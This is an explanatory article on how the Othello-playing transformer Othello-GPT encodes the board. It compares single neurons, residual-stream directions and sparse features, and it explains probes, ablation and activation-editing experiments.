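# Where Othello models encode the board: single neurons, directions and sparse features

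## Othello-GPT and the places where a board could be stored

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They found that they could recover the contents of all 64 squares from the numbers inside the network. Researchers have since used the model as a test case for interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute, because anyone can replay the moves and check what is on each square.

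How the network stores the board is harder to determine than whether it does. One neuron might represent one square, or the information about a square might be spread over hundreds of neurons that also help represent other squares. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some knowledge of the game and of the network's parts.

### The game

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every disc is black on one side and white on the other. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must outflank at least one opposing disc. This means enclosing an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, along a row, column or diagonal. The mover must then flip all the enclosed discs to their own colour. Players must move if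 they can and otherwise forfeit the turn. The game ends when neither side has a move.

In the federation's sample game, the same disc flips on each of the first two moves. In official notation, the letter gives the column and the number gives the row, counted from the top. White starts on D4 and E5, and Black on E4 and D5. Black plays C4, which traps D4 between C4 and E4, so D4 turns black. White replies on C3. The diagonal C3–D4–E5 now has a white disc at each end, so D4 turns white again.

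| | C3 | C4 | D4 | E4 | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | white | black | black | white |
| After Black C4 | empty | black | black | black | black | white |
| After White C3 | white | black | white | black | black | white |

It is Black's turn, and D3 is a legal move only because a white disc on D4 and then a black disc on D5 lie directly below it. If D4 had stayed black, D3 would be illegal. So anything that predicts Black's legal moves must correctly infer the color of D4 from the move list "C4, C3" alone.

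(Li and colleagues use the letter for the row, and their starting colours are the mirror image of the official ones. Some later authors also count columns from 0, which is why a square called C0 turns up in the literature.)

### What the model was given, and how well it plays

Li and colleagues represented each game as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The four centre squares have no token because their discs are there from the start. A centre square such as D4 can therefore change colour many times in a game without appearing in the input.

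The training set held 20 million games of random legal moves. The network receives up to 59 moves and, after each one, assigns a probability to every possible next move. Because the games are random, strategy doesn't help predict them, and the best possible prediction gives each of the *K* legal moves a probability of 1/*K* and every other move zero. Li and colleagues tested the network on held-out games and found that its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They trained another copy on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 games between human players, keeping the rest for validation, and its error rate was 5.17%. "Othello-GPT" normally means the model trained on random games.

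Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised sequences of moves by removing one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, and with it a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards had probably come up in training, but the network receives only moves, and the test sequences were new to it.

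The top prediction is a lenient measure. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability that the model puts on illegal moves. The sum stays small but grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Passes add a difficulty. When White has no move, Black moves twice, and nothing in the input marks the fact. To tell whose turn it is after a pass, the model would have to work out from the board that one player was stuck. (Accounts of the original vocabulary differ slightly. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, counts 61 entries and describes the extra one as a token for passing.)

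### Why the board takes work to compute

A programmer would solve the task by replaying the game, starting from the four initial discs, applying each move in order and flipping the discs it outflanks. Each board depends on the one before it. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board that have been there since the opening, and the same disc can flip several times.

Othello-GPT has no such loop. It processes all the moves of a game in parallel through eight layers, so it has only eight sequential steps, as Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) point out in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. A game can last 60 moves. The computation at move 30 also can't start from the finished board of move 29. Suppose the board at each move is complete only after layer 5. At move 30, layer 5 can use only what layers 0 to 4 produced at move 29, and that board is not finished yet. The network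 must therefore use some shortcut that works on half-computed boards.

Othello-GPT is trained only to predict correct move probabilities, which does not require it to store the complete board anywhere. Whether D3 is legal, for example, depends only on the lines that run through D3. The full board can nevertheless be recovered from the network, but this is an empirical finding that the training objective did not guarantee.

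### One pass through the network

Given the input "C4, C3", the network looks up a learned vector of 512 numbers for the second move, C3, and adds another vector that marks the move's place in the sequence of moves. The sum is the start of the residual stream, a list of 512 numbers that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Each move in the game has its own stream.

Eight layers follow, numbered 0 to 7. Each has two blocks, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write their effect on the stream *x* at move *t* in essentially this way:

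$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \text{Att}_h(x_{\le t}^{l})$$

$$x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

The first line describes eight attention heads. A head copies information from the streams of earlier moves into the current one, and it is the only kind of part that can do so. Without attention, the stream at C3 would contain no trace of C4. The second line describes the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), a block that works on one stream at a time and consists of 2,048 neurons. Neuron *i* computes one number, its activation:

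$$a_i = \text{GELU}(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot x + b_i)$$

The neuron multiplies each of the stream's 512 entries by the matching input weight in $w_i^{\text{in}}$, sums the products and adds a constant. GELU turns this sum into the activation $a_i$, which is nearly zero for clearly negative sums and almost equal to the sum for clearly positive ones. The neuron then adds $a_i \, w_i^{\text{out}}$ to the stream, where the output weights $w_i^{\text{out}}$ are another 512 numbers. The direction of this addition is fixed, and $a_i$ determines its size.

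After layer 7, a final table of weights turns the stream into one score per move. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by making them positive and scaling them to sum to one. The network also rescales the stream before each block, but the formulas leave out this step. The eight layers contain about 25 million weights, two thirds of them in the MLP blocks.

### Four places to look

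Little in the design of Othello-GPT favours storing the state of a square, such as D4, in a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 37th of its 512 numbers. Heads and neurons read the stream through weighted sums and write to it by addition, so rotating the entire 512-dimensional space and all the weights to match would give practically the same predictions from entirely different coordinates. Training also works against it. Nanda notes that Li and colleagues trained the model with residual dropout, which zeroes random entries of what each block adds to the stream. A fact stored in one entry would keep vanishing during training, and he suspects that the model built in some redundancy as a result.

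**MLP neurons.** The case for neurons is better, because GELU acts on each one separately and rotating the activations would change what the layer computes. If any unit in the network has a meaning of its own, a neuron is a reasonable guess. But later layers don't read a neuron's activation directly. They receive the vector that the neuron added to the residual stream, mixed with the contributions of everything else. A neuron in layer 5 that is active whenever D4 is white may only be responding to something that earlier layers wrote into the stream, so removing the neuron may not remove the state of D4 from the model.

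Othello-GPT's 64 attention heads carry information about the moves played. Nanda and colleagues describe heads in the earliest layer as broadcasting which squares have been played. This nearly determines which squares are empty, since an occupied square never becomes empty again. A disc's colour is harder to determine because it depends on the flips, and so on the order of the moves and what else was on the board.

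**Directions in the stream.** A direction is a vector *v* of 512 weights, and the value of the stream along it is the weighted sum $v \cdot x$. A single coordinate is a direction with all but one weight set to zero. A direction could encode the state of D4 even if no single coordinate or neuron seemed related to it. Nanda and colleagues found such directions, provided they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few vectors at a time. These vectors, called dictionary entries, are also directions.

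The four places overlap. Each neuron reads from one direction and writes to another, and a direction that carries a square's state must get its content from some set of heads and neurons. Researchers who disagree about where the board is may therefore be describing different stages of the same computation.

### Probes, ablation and F1

The evidence relies on three main tools. The first is the linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. For one square it computes softmax(*Wx*), where *W* holds 512 weights for each of the three possible states, so it can detect only information that a weighted sum can extract. High accuracy shows that the information is present in that form, but not that the network uses it. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score means little unless we know how well simple features of the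 input predict the answer. A probe that always guesses "empty" is right about 53% of the time on this board, according to Li and colleagues.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular neuron or direction. The researcher replaces the neuron's activation, or the residual stream's value along the direction, with zero or with its average over many positions, then runs the rest of the pass and measures how much worse the predictions become. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses both zero and the average. A large drop in performance is good evidence that the neuron or direction mattered, but a small drop is weaker evidence that it did not, because another part of the model may compensate. Nanda saw signs that the last MLP block compensated for changes he had made elsewhere.

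The F1 score grades a neuron as a yes/no detector of some property, for example "D4 is white". One first picks a threshold above which the neuron counts as on (Singh and colleagues used a tenth of its highest activation). Precision *P* is the share of "on" positions in which the property really holds, recall *R* is the share of positions with the property in which the neuron is on, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

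Suppose a neuron is on in 100 positions, and the property it detects is present in 90 of them and in 30 others where the neuron is off. Its precision is 0.90, its recall 0.75 and its F1 about 0.82. Accuracy would overstate how well a neuron detects a rare property. If the property is present in 2% of positions, a neuron that never switches on has an accuracy of 98% but an F1 of zero.

### How much there is to store

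Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, label each square of the 8-by-8 board as holding a disc of the player to move, holding a disc of the opponent, or being empty. That makes 64 × 3 = 192 properties of the form "this square is in this state". The four centre squares are never empty, so only 188 of these are possible.

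The board can be stored in fewer numbers than that. A square can be in only one of its three states at a time, so two numbers are enough to identify the state, and one is enough for each of the four centre squares, which gives 60 × 2 + 4 = 124. Nanda allows two numbers for every square and gets 128, a quarter of the stream's 512 dimensions, which he calls a major investment for the model.

Othello-GPT's residual stream has room for a separate direction for every square, with most of its dimensions left over. A single MLP block has 2,048 neurons, more than ten for each of the 188 properties, and the whole network has 16,384. The network is large enough to give every square state its own neuron, so its size doesn't force it to spread the board over many neurons.

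## The single-neuron hypothesis and how it can be tested

The single-neuron hypothesis is the claim that a network has a separate neuron for each concept. In Othello-GPT, the concepts are the 188 possible square states, such as "D4 is theirs", and the neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks. If the hypothesis is true, some neuron is on whenever D4 is theirs and off otherwise. The later layers would get this fact about D4 from that neuron, so they would lose it if a researcher switched the neuron off.

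The first part is the easiest to check, but a good result there does not prove all three, though people often assume it does. The best-known example of a single meaningful neuron in a language model shows why.

### From the grandmother cell to the sentiment neuron

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which a fairly small number of active cells, each about as specific in meaning as a word, account for what an animal perceives at a given moment. The extreme version is the "grandmother cell", which fires when you see your grandmother and at no other time. Barlow didn't go that far, since he expected many cells to be active at once, but some recordings from human brains look close to a grandmother cell. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron that responds to pictures of Jennifer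 Aniston.

The most famous example in artificial networks is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. They gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable, but one unit came to track this. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They concluded that this unit contained almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

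The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two figures show only that the other 4,095 units add little to this one, not how well they would do without it. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). Removing the sentiment neuron barely hurt their classifier and sometimes helped it, and a classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron. The neuron did respond to sentiment, but much of the information was also available in other neurons.

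The claim that a neuron responds to X is therefore different from the claim that it holds X. Radford and colleagues also had evidence relevant to the second claim. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, the reviews were mostly favourable or unfavourable, respectively. But this experiment shows only that the unit can influence the output, and other units might have the same influence.

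Later work on sentiment moved from single neurons to directions. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment in a range of large language models, and that intervening on this direction changes the models' behaviour.

### Local and distributed codes

The alternative to dedicated neurons, a distributed code, also has a long history. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a code local if it uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed code, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. They grant that local codes are easier to understand, but argue for distributed codes on grounds of efficiency and generalisation. For example, a network might learn that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections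 of the units that are active for "chimpanzee". If "gorilla" activates many of the same units, the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If each animal had its own unit, learning about chimpanzees would not change the network's predictions about gorillas without some extra mechanism.

Many codes fall between the two definitions. Simon Thorpe's 1989 article "Local vs. distributed coding" illustrates this with coloured shapes, and Olah (2023) revisits his examples in *Distributed Representations*. With four colours and four shapes, a purely local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination, such as "green square". A second code needs eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and a green square turns on two of them. The most compact code needs four neurons, whose on/off patterns number the 16 objects in binary, and no neuron means anything by itself.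 Thorpe also described an intermediate code in which, for example, neurons A and B together mean "green" while each also helps to represent other colours.

Olah argues that these codes differ in two separate ways and do not fall on a single scale from least to most distributed. The eight-neuron code uses composition, spreading the green square over two neurons that each have a clear meaning. The compact code uses superposition, which means that unrelated things share the same neurons.

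Nobody proposes that Othello-GPT has a neuron for each complete board, so its code for the board must be compositional. The dispute is about what the components are, and the answer can depend on which property we consider. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000) makes the general point that almost every representation is local for some properties and distributed for others. For example, a neuron that is on only when C3 is empty, D4 is theirs and E5 is mine is dedicated to that line of squares. It is only part of the code for the state of D4, because D4 can be theirs in many positions where the neuron is off.

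A linear probe could still read D4 by adding up many neurons that each respond to a different arrangement involving D4. Olah points out that a linear probe for "red" would likewise succeed on the purely local code for coloured shapes by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, even though no single neuron in that code represents "red".

### Two squares and two neurons

A minimal example shows how a network could store a square's state perfectly without giving it a neuron. Take two squares, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each equal to +1 (mine) or −1 (theirs) with equal chance and independently of each other. Two neurons store them as a sum and a difference:

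$$n_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose you can see only $n_1$ and want to know $s_1$. Half the time the squares agree, so $n_1$ is 1.41 or −1.41 and its sign gives the answer. The other half, $n_1$ is zero and you have to guess. Your accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. Neuron 2 alone is also 75% accurate. But the weighted sum in the last column equals $s_1$ in every row, so a linear probe that reads both neurons is right 100% of the time.

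The gap widens with more squares. If each of 64 neurons holds a different sum and difference of the values of 64 such squares, the best single neuron predicts $s_1$ with about 55% accuracy, barely better than chance, while the right direction still gives 100%. Someone who examined these neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network encodes almost nothing about the board.

The example involves no superposition. There are two facts and two neurons, and the directions for $s_1$ and $s_2$ are at right angles, so neither fact interferes with the other. The code is a local code rotated by 45 degrees. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of rotation as one of three ways a neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. Olah calls it a trivial sense of "distributed", since the rotation leaves the geometry of the code unchanged.

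### Why rotation matters for neurons and not for the stream

Whether the rotation matters depends on what $n_1$ and $n_2$ are. It doesn't matter if they are two coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose a later neuron read $s_1$ with weights (1, 0) before the rotation. With weights (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, it receives the same number. If *R* is a rotation, then $(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w\cdot x$ for any weights *w* and any stream *x*, so we can rotate the whole stream, and the weights to match, without changing the predictions.

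Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested whether rotating the residual stream changes a trained language model's loss. They first replaced the standard rescaling step, which depends slightly on the choice of coordinates, with one that doesn't. Then they multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The loss changed much less than it varies between training runs.

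Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other. The theory doesn't predict this, because it implies that the coordinates are arbitrary. To explain these outliers, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reproduced them in a model with 200 million parameters. They also trained models with random rotations built in, which performed just as well with no such outliers in the stream, so transformers don't need them. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduced the outliers in a model of only 12 million parameters and also attributes them to Adam.

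So a single coordinate of the stream may sometimes mean something. But if coordinate 37 stood for D4, it would probably stand for something else in the next training run. McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation, and that a single matrix multiplication translates one model's features into another's.

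The activation function removes this freedom for MLP neurons. If two neurons have weighted sums of 3 and −3, GELU leaves the 3 almost unchanged and turns the −3 into nearly zero, so the output is about (3, 0). If the pair is first rotated as in the example above, the sums become 0 and 4.24, GELU leaves both almost unchanged, and rotating back gives about (3, −3) instead. Mixing the neurons of an MLP block therefore generally changes what the block computes, although reordering them does not.

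Interpretability researchers call a set of coordinates like this a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind, because it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron has a meaning in a privileged basis. They add that such a basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers have to test whether they do.

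### Superposition, and why capacity doesn't settle the matter

The main reason a network might not dedicate a neuron to each feature is that it has too few neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own slightly overlapping direction. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, the readings for others shift a little.

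Interference between features is tolerable when each is rarely active, because they then seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this with small networks that must represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. If the features are active most of the time, the network represents only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

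There is little pressure for superposition in Othello-GPT from the board alone, since specifying the board takes 124 numbers and the residual stream has 512 dimensions. Square states also aren't rare, as exactly one third of the 192 labels are true on every board. But the model may also keep track of other things, such as the lines of discs that make a move legal. There are 960 possible lines, counting each combination of an empty square, a direction and a number of discs to flip, and most are absent from most positions. If the model gave each line its own direction in the stream, alongside the square states, it would need superposition because the lines alone far outnumber the 512 dimensions.

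A single MLP block has 2,048 neurons, enough for all 192 labels and all 960 lines, so a shortage of neurons can't rule out the single-neuron hypothesis here. But training rewards correct predictions, and the two-neuron example shows that a network can mix facts together without losing accuracy, even when it has a neuron available for each. The layer's neurons also don't have to represent every square state, because the residual stream can carry that information past the layer. Only measurements on the trained network can show whether it represents facts in single neurons or mixes them across several.

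### What the tests can show

It helps to see how the tests behave on codes we already understand. The table below compares three ways for two neurons to store $s_1$. In the dedicated code, neuron 1 equals $s_1$ and neuron 2 equals $s_2$. In the duplicated code both neurons equal $s_1$. The mixed code is the sum and difference from above. (The participation ratio measures how many neurons share the probe's weight. For the duplicated code the table assumes that the probe splits its weight evenly.)

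| | Dedicated | Duplicated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe on both neurons | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the best single neuron | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Best single-neuron F1 for "$s_1$ is +1" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Participation ratio of the probe's weights | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the same probe with neuron 1 set to zero | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The first row is the most likely to mislead. A linear probe can put all its weight on one neuron, as it does on the dedicated code, so high accuracy doesn't show that a code is distributed, although people often take it as evidence of that. The linear probes in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* recover the squares of Othello-GPT's board with 99% accuracy, which on its own is compatible with all three columns.

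The most direct test of the single-neuron hypothesis is to score every neuron as a detector of a given square state, such as "D4 is theirs", and keep the best. If the hypothesis is right, the best neuron for each square state should have an F1 close to 1. Running the same search over the features of a sparse autoencoder and averaging the best F1 over all square states gives the coverage score. One should pick the best neuron on one set of games and score it on another, because the best of 16,384 neurons will look good partly by luck.

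Middling F1 scores should be compared with a baseline. A neuron that is always on has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share *p* of positions in which the property holds, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For a property that holds half the time, this baseline is 0.67. A neuron with an F1 of 0.67 would then do no better than one that is always on, and the mixed code's 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds. For a property that holds in 5% of positions, the baseline is below 0.10, and an F1 of 0.67 would be strong evidence that the neuron is related to the property.

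Looking at precision and recall separately can also help show how a neuron's meaning differs from its label. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high precision with low recall may mean that the neuron represents something narrower than the label, as a neuron for a whole line of squares would. Low precision with high recall can mean that it represents something broader, or several unrelated things. They searched for neurons that respond to two-word expressions such as "social security" and found many that separated the expression almost perfectly from phrases sharing just one of its words. On ordinary text, the same neurons responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. A neuron can therefore pass a test because the test set leaves out other inputs that activate it. This is less of a problem in Othello, where researchers can generate any number of games and label every square exactly, but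 they can still miss a second meaning that appears only in rare positions.

**Probes restricted to *k* neurons.** If no single neuron is good enough, the next question is how many are needed. Gurnee and colleagues trained linear probes on at most *k* neurons, varying *k* from 256 down to 1, for more than 100 features in seven language models. Finding the best set of *k* neurons is a hard search problem, so their main shortcut was to train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, retrain on those and repeat. Accuracy is high even at *k* = 1 if a feature has a dedicated neuron, but should start low and climb as *k* grows if the feature is distributed across neurons. For "social security", the sum of three neurons in one layer distinguished the expression almost perfectly from the other word pairs they tested, although each neuron also responded to many other things.

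A probe's performance can improve as *k* rises above 1 even without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a network with separate neurons for different kinds of athlete. No single neuron detects athletes in general, but a handful together do, and each has one clear meaning. This case can be detected by checking whether the neurons are active at the same time. A footballer neuron and a baseball-player neuron respond to different examples, whereas in superposition several neurons respond to the same one. Combinations of features are harder to distinguish from superposition. If a model has one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer", a probe for living female soccer players needs all three, and all three are active together.

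**The spread of the probe's weights.** A probe with no limit on *k* has a weight for every coordinate, and one can measure how evenly it spreads them. The participation ratio of the weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^4}.$$

The ratio is 1 if a single coordinate has all the weight and *d* if all *d* coordinates have equal weight. A random direction falls in between, because some of its entries are large by chance. Its entries behave like draws from a bell curve, for which the average fourth power is three times the square of the average second power, so the ratio is about *d*/3. That is about 171 for the 512-dimensional stream and about 683 for the 2,048 neurons of an MLP block.

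In the residual stream, a value near 171 is very weak evidence for either a local or a distributed code, because any code would give roughly that value after a random rotation, even one that started with a coordinate for each square. A value near 1 would be surprising. The measure is more informative among MLP neurons, but it depends on how the researcher trained the probe. If ten neurons all encode the same fact, a probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to use all ten and give a ratio near 10, even though any one of them would be enough. A probe with a penalty that favours zero weights may use only one and give a ratio near 1. Neurons also differ in the size of their activations, so researchers should put these on a common scale first.

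**Switching a neuron off.** The three tests so far only examine activations. Testing the third part of the hypothesis, that the rest of the network depends on this neuron, requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond almost exclusively to French text and fixed them at zero. In a model with about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction loss on French by 8% and left other text almost unaffected. In a model with about 524,000 neurons, switching off one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. They considered these neurons specific to French, so the two models differ in how much they depend on any one of them. Othello-GPT has 16,384 neurons, which makes it closer in size to the smaller model, but it may not behave the same way.

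Average loss over all moves is too insensitive to show whether a model has lost the state of one square. The state of D4 matters only for moves whose lines run through it, so a model without that information could still get most other moves right. A better test is to switch off the neuron and look only at positions where the state of D4 decides whether some move is legal, checking whether the model now gets that move wrong. The test should also include a probe for D4 on the later layers. If the probe still reads D4 correctly with the neuron off, the state has reached those layers by another route.

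A backup neuron can still hide the effect, as in the duplicated code, where switching off neuron 1 alone doesn't reduce the probe's accuracy. Switching off several neurons together tests for this. When both neurons in the duplicated code are set to zero, the probe's accuracy drops to 50%. In a real network, one would switch off the best detector of D4, then the best two, then the best ten, and compare the damage each time with the damage from switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

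## Square states as directions in the residual stream

Most of the evidence about where Othello-GPT encodes the board comes from the residual stream rather than from single neurons. Researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the stream, then edited the stream to see whether the model's predictions changed to match. The results are consistent with each square having its own directions in the stream. Researchers needed two attempts to find these directions because the first probes used labels that no linear probe could recover from this model.

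### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty and trained probes to predict these labels from the residual stream after each layer. Their linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. They then added a hidden layer to the probe, giving softmax($W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2x)$), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This reduced the error rate to 1.7% for the stream after layer 6.

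A probe with a hidden layer can compute things itself, so it might work out the board from traces of the moves even if the model has not. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random weights, whose stream also carries traces of the moves. The hidden layer hardly helped there. After the network's first layer, the error rate was 25.5%, compared with 26.7% for a linear probe. The trained model must therefore have worked out most of the board itself. Li and colleagues concluded that it represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

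The linear probes could tell which squares were occupied, but very little about the colour of the discs on them. After *t* moves, 60 − *t* of the 64 squares are empty, which averages to 30/64, or 47%, over moves 1 to 59. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the other 53%, an error rate of about 26.5%. The linear probes had almost exactly this error rate on the random network, and did only a few points better on the trained model. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the linear black/white probe on the same trained weights, its error rate was about 25%.

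(In a footnote, Li and colleagues give 47% as the error rate of a probe that always guesses "empty", which would make it right 53% of the time. The count above suggests that the two numbers are the wrong way round. Garg puts chance accuracy at 46%, which agrees with the count.)

### Mine, theirs and empty

While looking at neurons, Nanda found evidence that the model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Some neurons were active on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, seemed to respond to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. In both cases, D1 holds a disc of the opponent and E2 a disc of the player about to move.

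Relative labels ("mine" and "theirs") suit the task better than colours. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. A model that uses relative labels therefore needs only one set of rules for legal moves, instead of one for each colour.

The arithmetic explains why the linear probes failed. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour *c*, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product *mt*.

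| Player to move | Disc | *m* | *t* | *c* = *mt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | theirs | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

If the stream holds *m* along one direction and *t* along another, a linear probe computes a score *am* + *bt* + *d*, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The scores in the two black rows add up to 2*d*, and so do the scores in the two white rows. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights gets all four rows right.

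A hidden layer solves the problem with two units, because

$$mt = \text{ReLU}(m+t) + \text{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1$$

in every row. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something of this kind, combining whose turn it was with who owned the disc. The question was open at the time. Nanda reports that Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation underneath the probe, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the authors of the original work, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

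Nanda tested the idea by training a linear probe on only the odd-numbered moves or only the even-numbered moves. Within each set, colour and ownership are the same up to a sign, and the probe was nearly perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves once he flipped its output.

Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes on all moves with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty". The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe got wrong. The first three columns of results come from Li and colleagues and the last from Nanda and colleagues, who used the same trained model.

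| Stream read after layer | Random network, black/white, linear | Trained, black/white, linear | Trained, black/white, hidden layer | Trained, mine/theirs, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
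| 7 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

With mine/theirs labels, the linear probe is more accurate than the nonlinear one at every layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and matched the accuracies for these labels to within 0.1 percentage points at each layer, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

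The model may arrive at relative labels through its attention heads. Players normally alternate, so a head that attends to every second move back from the current one picks out one player's moves without determining which player is Black. Both groups found such heads. In Hazineh and colleagues' model, nearly all the attention in layers 2 and 3 belonged to heads that followed only "my" moves or only "their" moves.

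A pass breaks the alternation of turns, but the model seems to have some way of handling this. Garg found that its top prediction was still legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% of all positions.

### Editing the board by gradient descent

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses its board representation by editing the activations so that the probe read a different board, then checking whether the model's move predictions changed. They used the nonlinear black/white probe, before anyone knew about the linear directions. The procedure had four steps.

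1. They ran the model on a partial game up to a chosen layer and took the stream at the last move. The streams at earlier moves stayed as they were.
2. They picked one square, for example a white disc to turn black. The target board *B′* was the real board with only that square changed.
3. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the stream itself, in small steps that made the probe more likely to report *B′*:

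$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far it is from *B′*, and $\alpha$ is the step size.
4. They ran the next layer, edited its output in the same way, and continued to the end of the network.

If *N* moves were legal on the altered board *B′*, Li and colleagues took the model's *N* most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Without any edit, the model's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors. With edits after five successive layers, starting at layer 3, the average fell to 0.12. Each illegal move among the *N* takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

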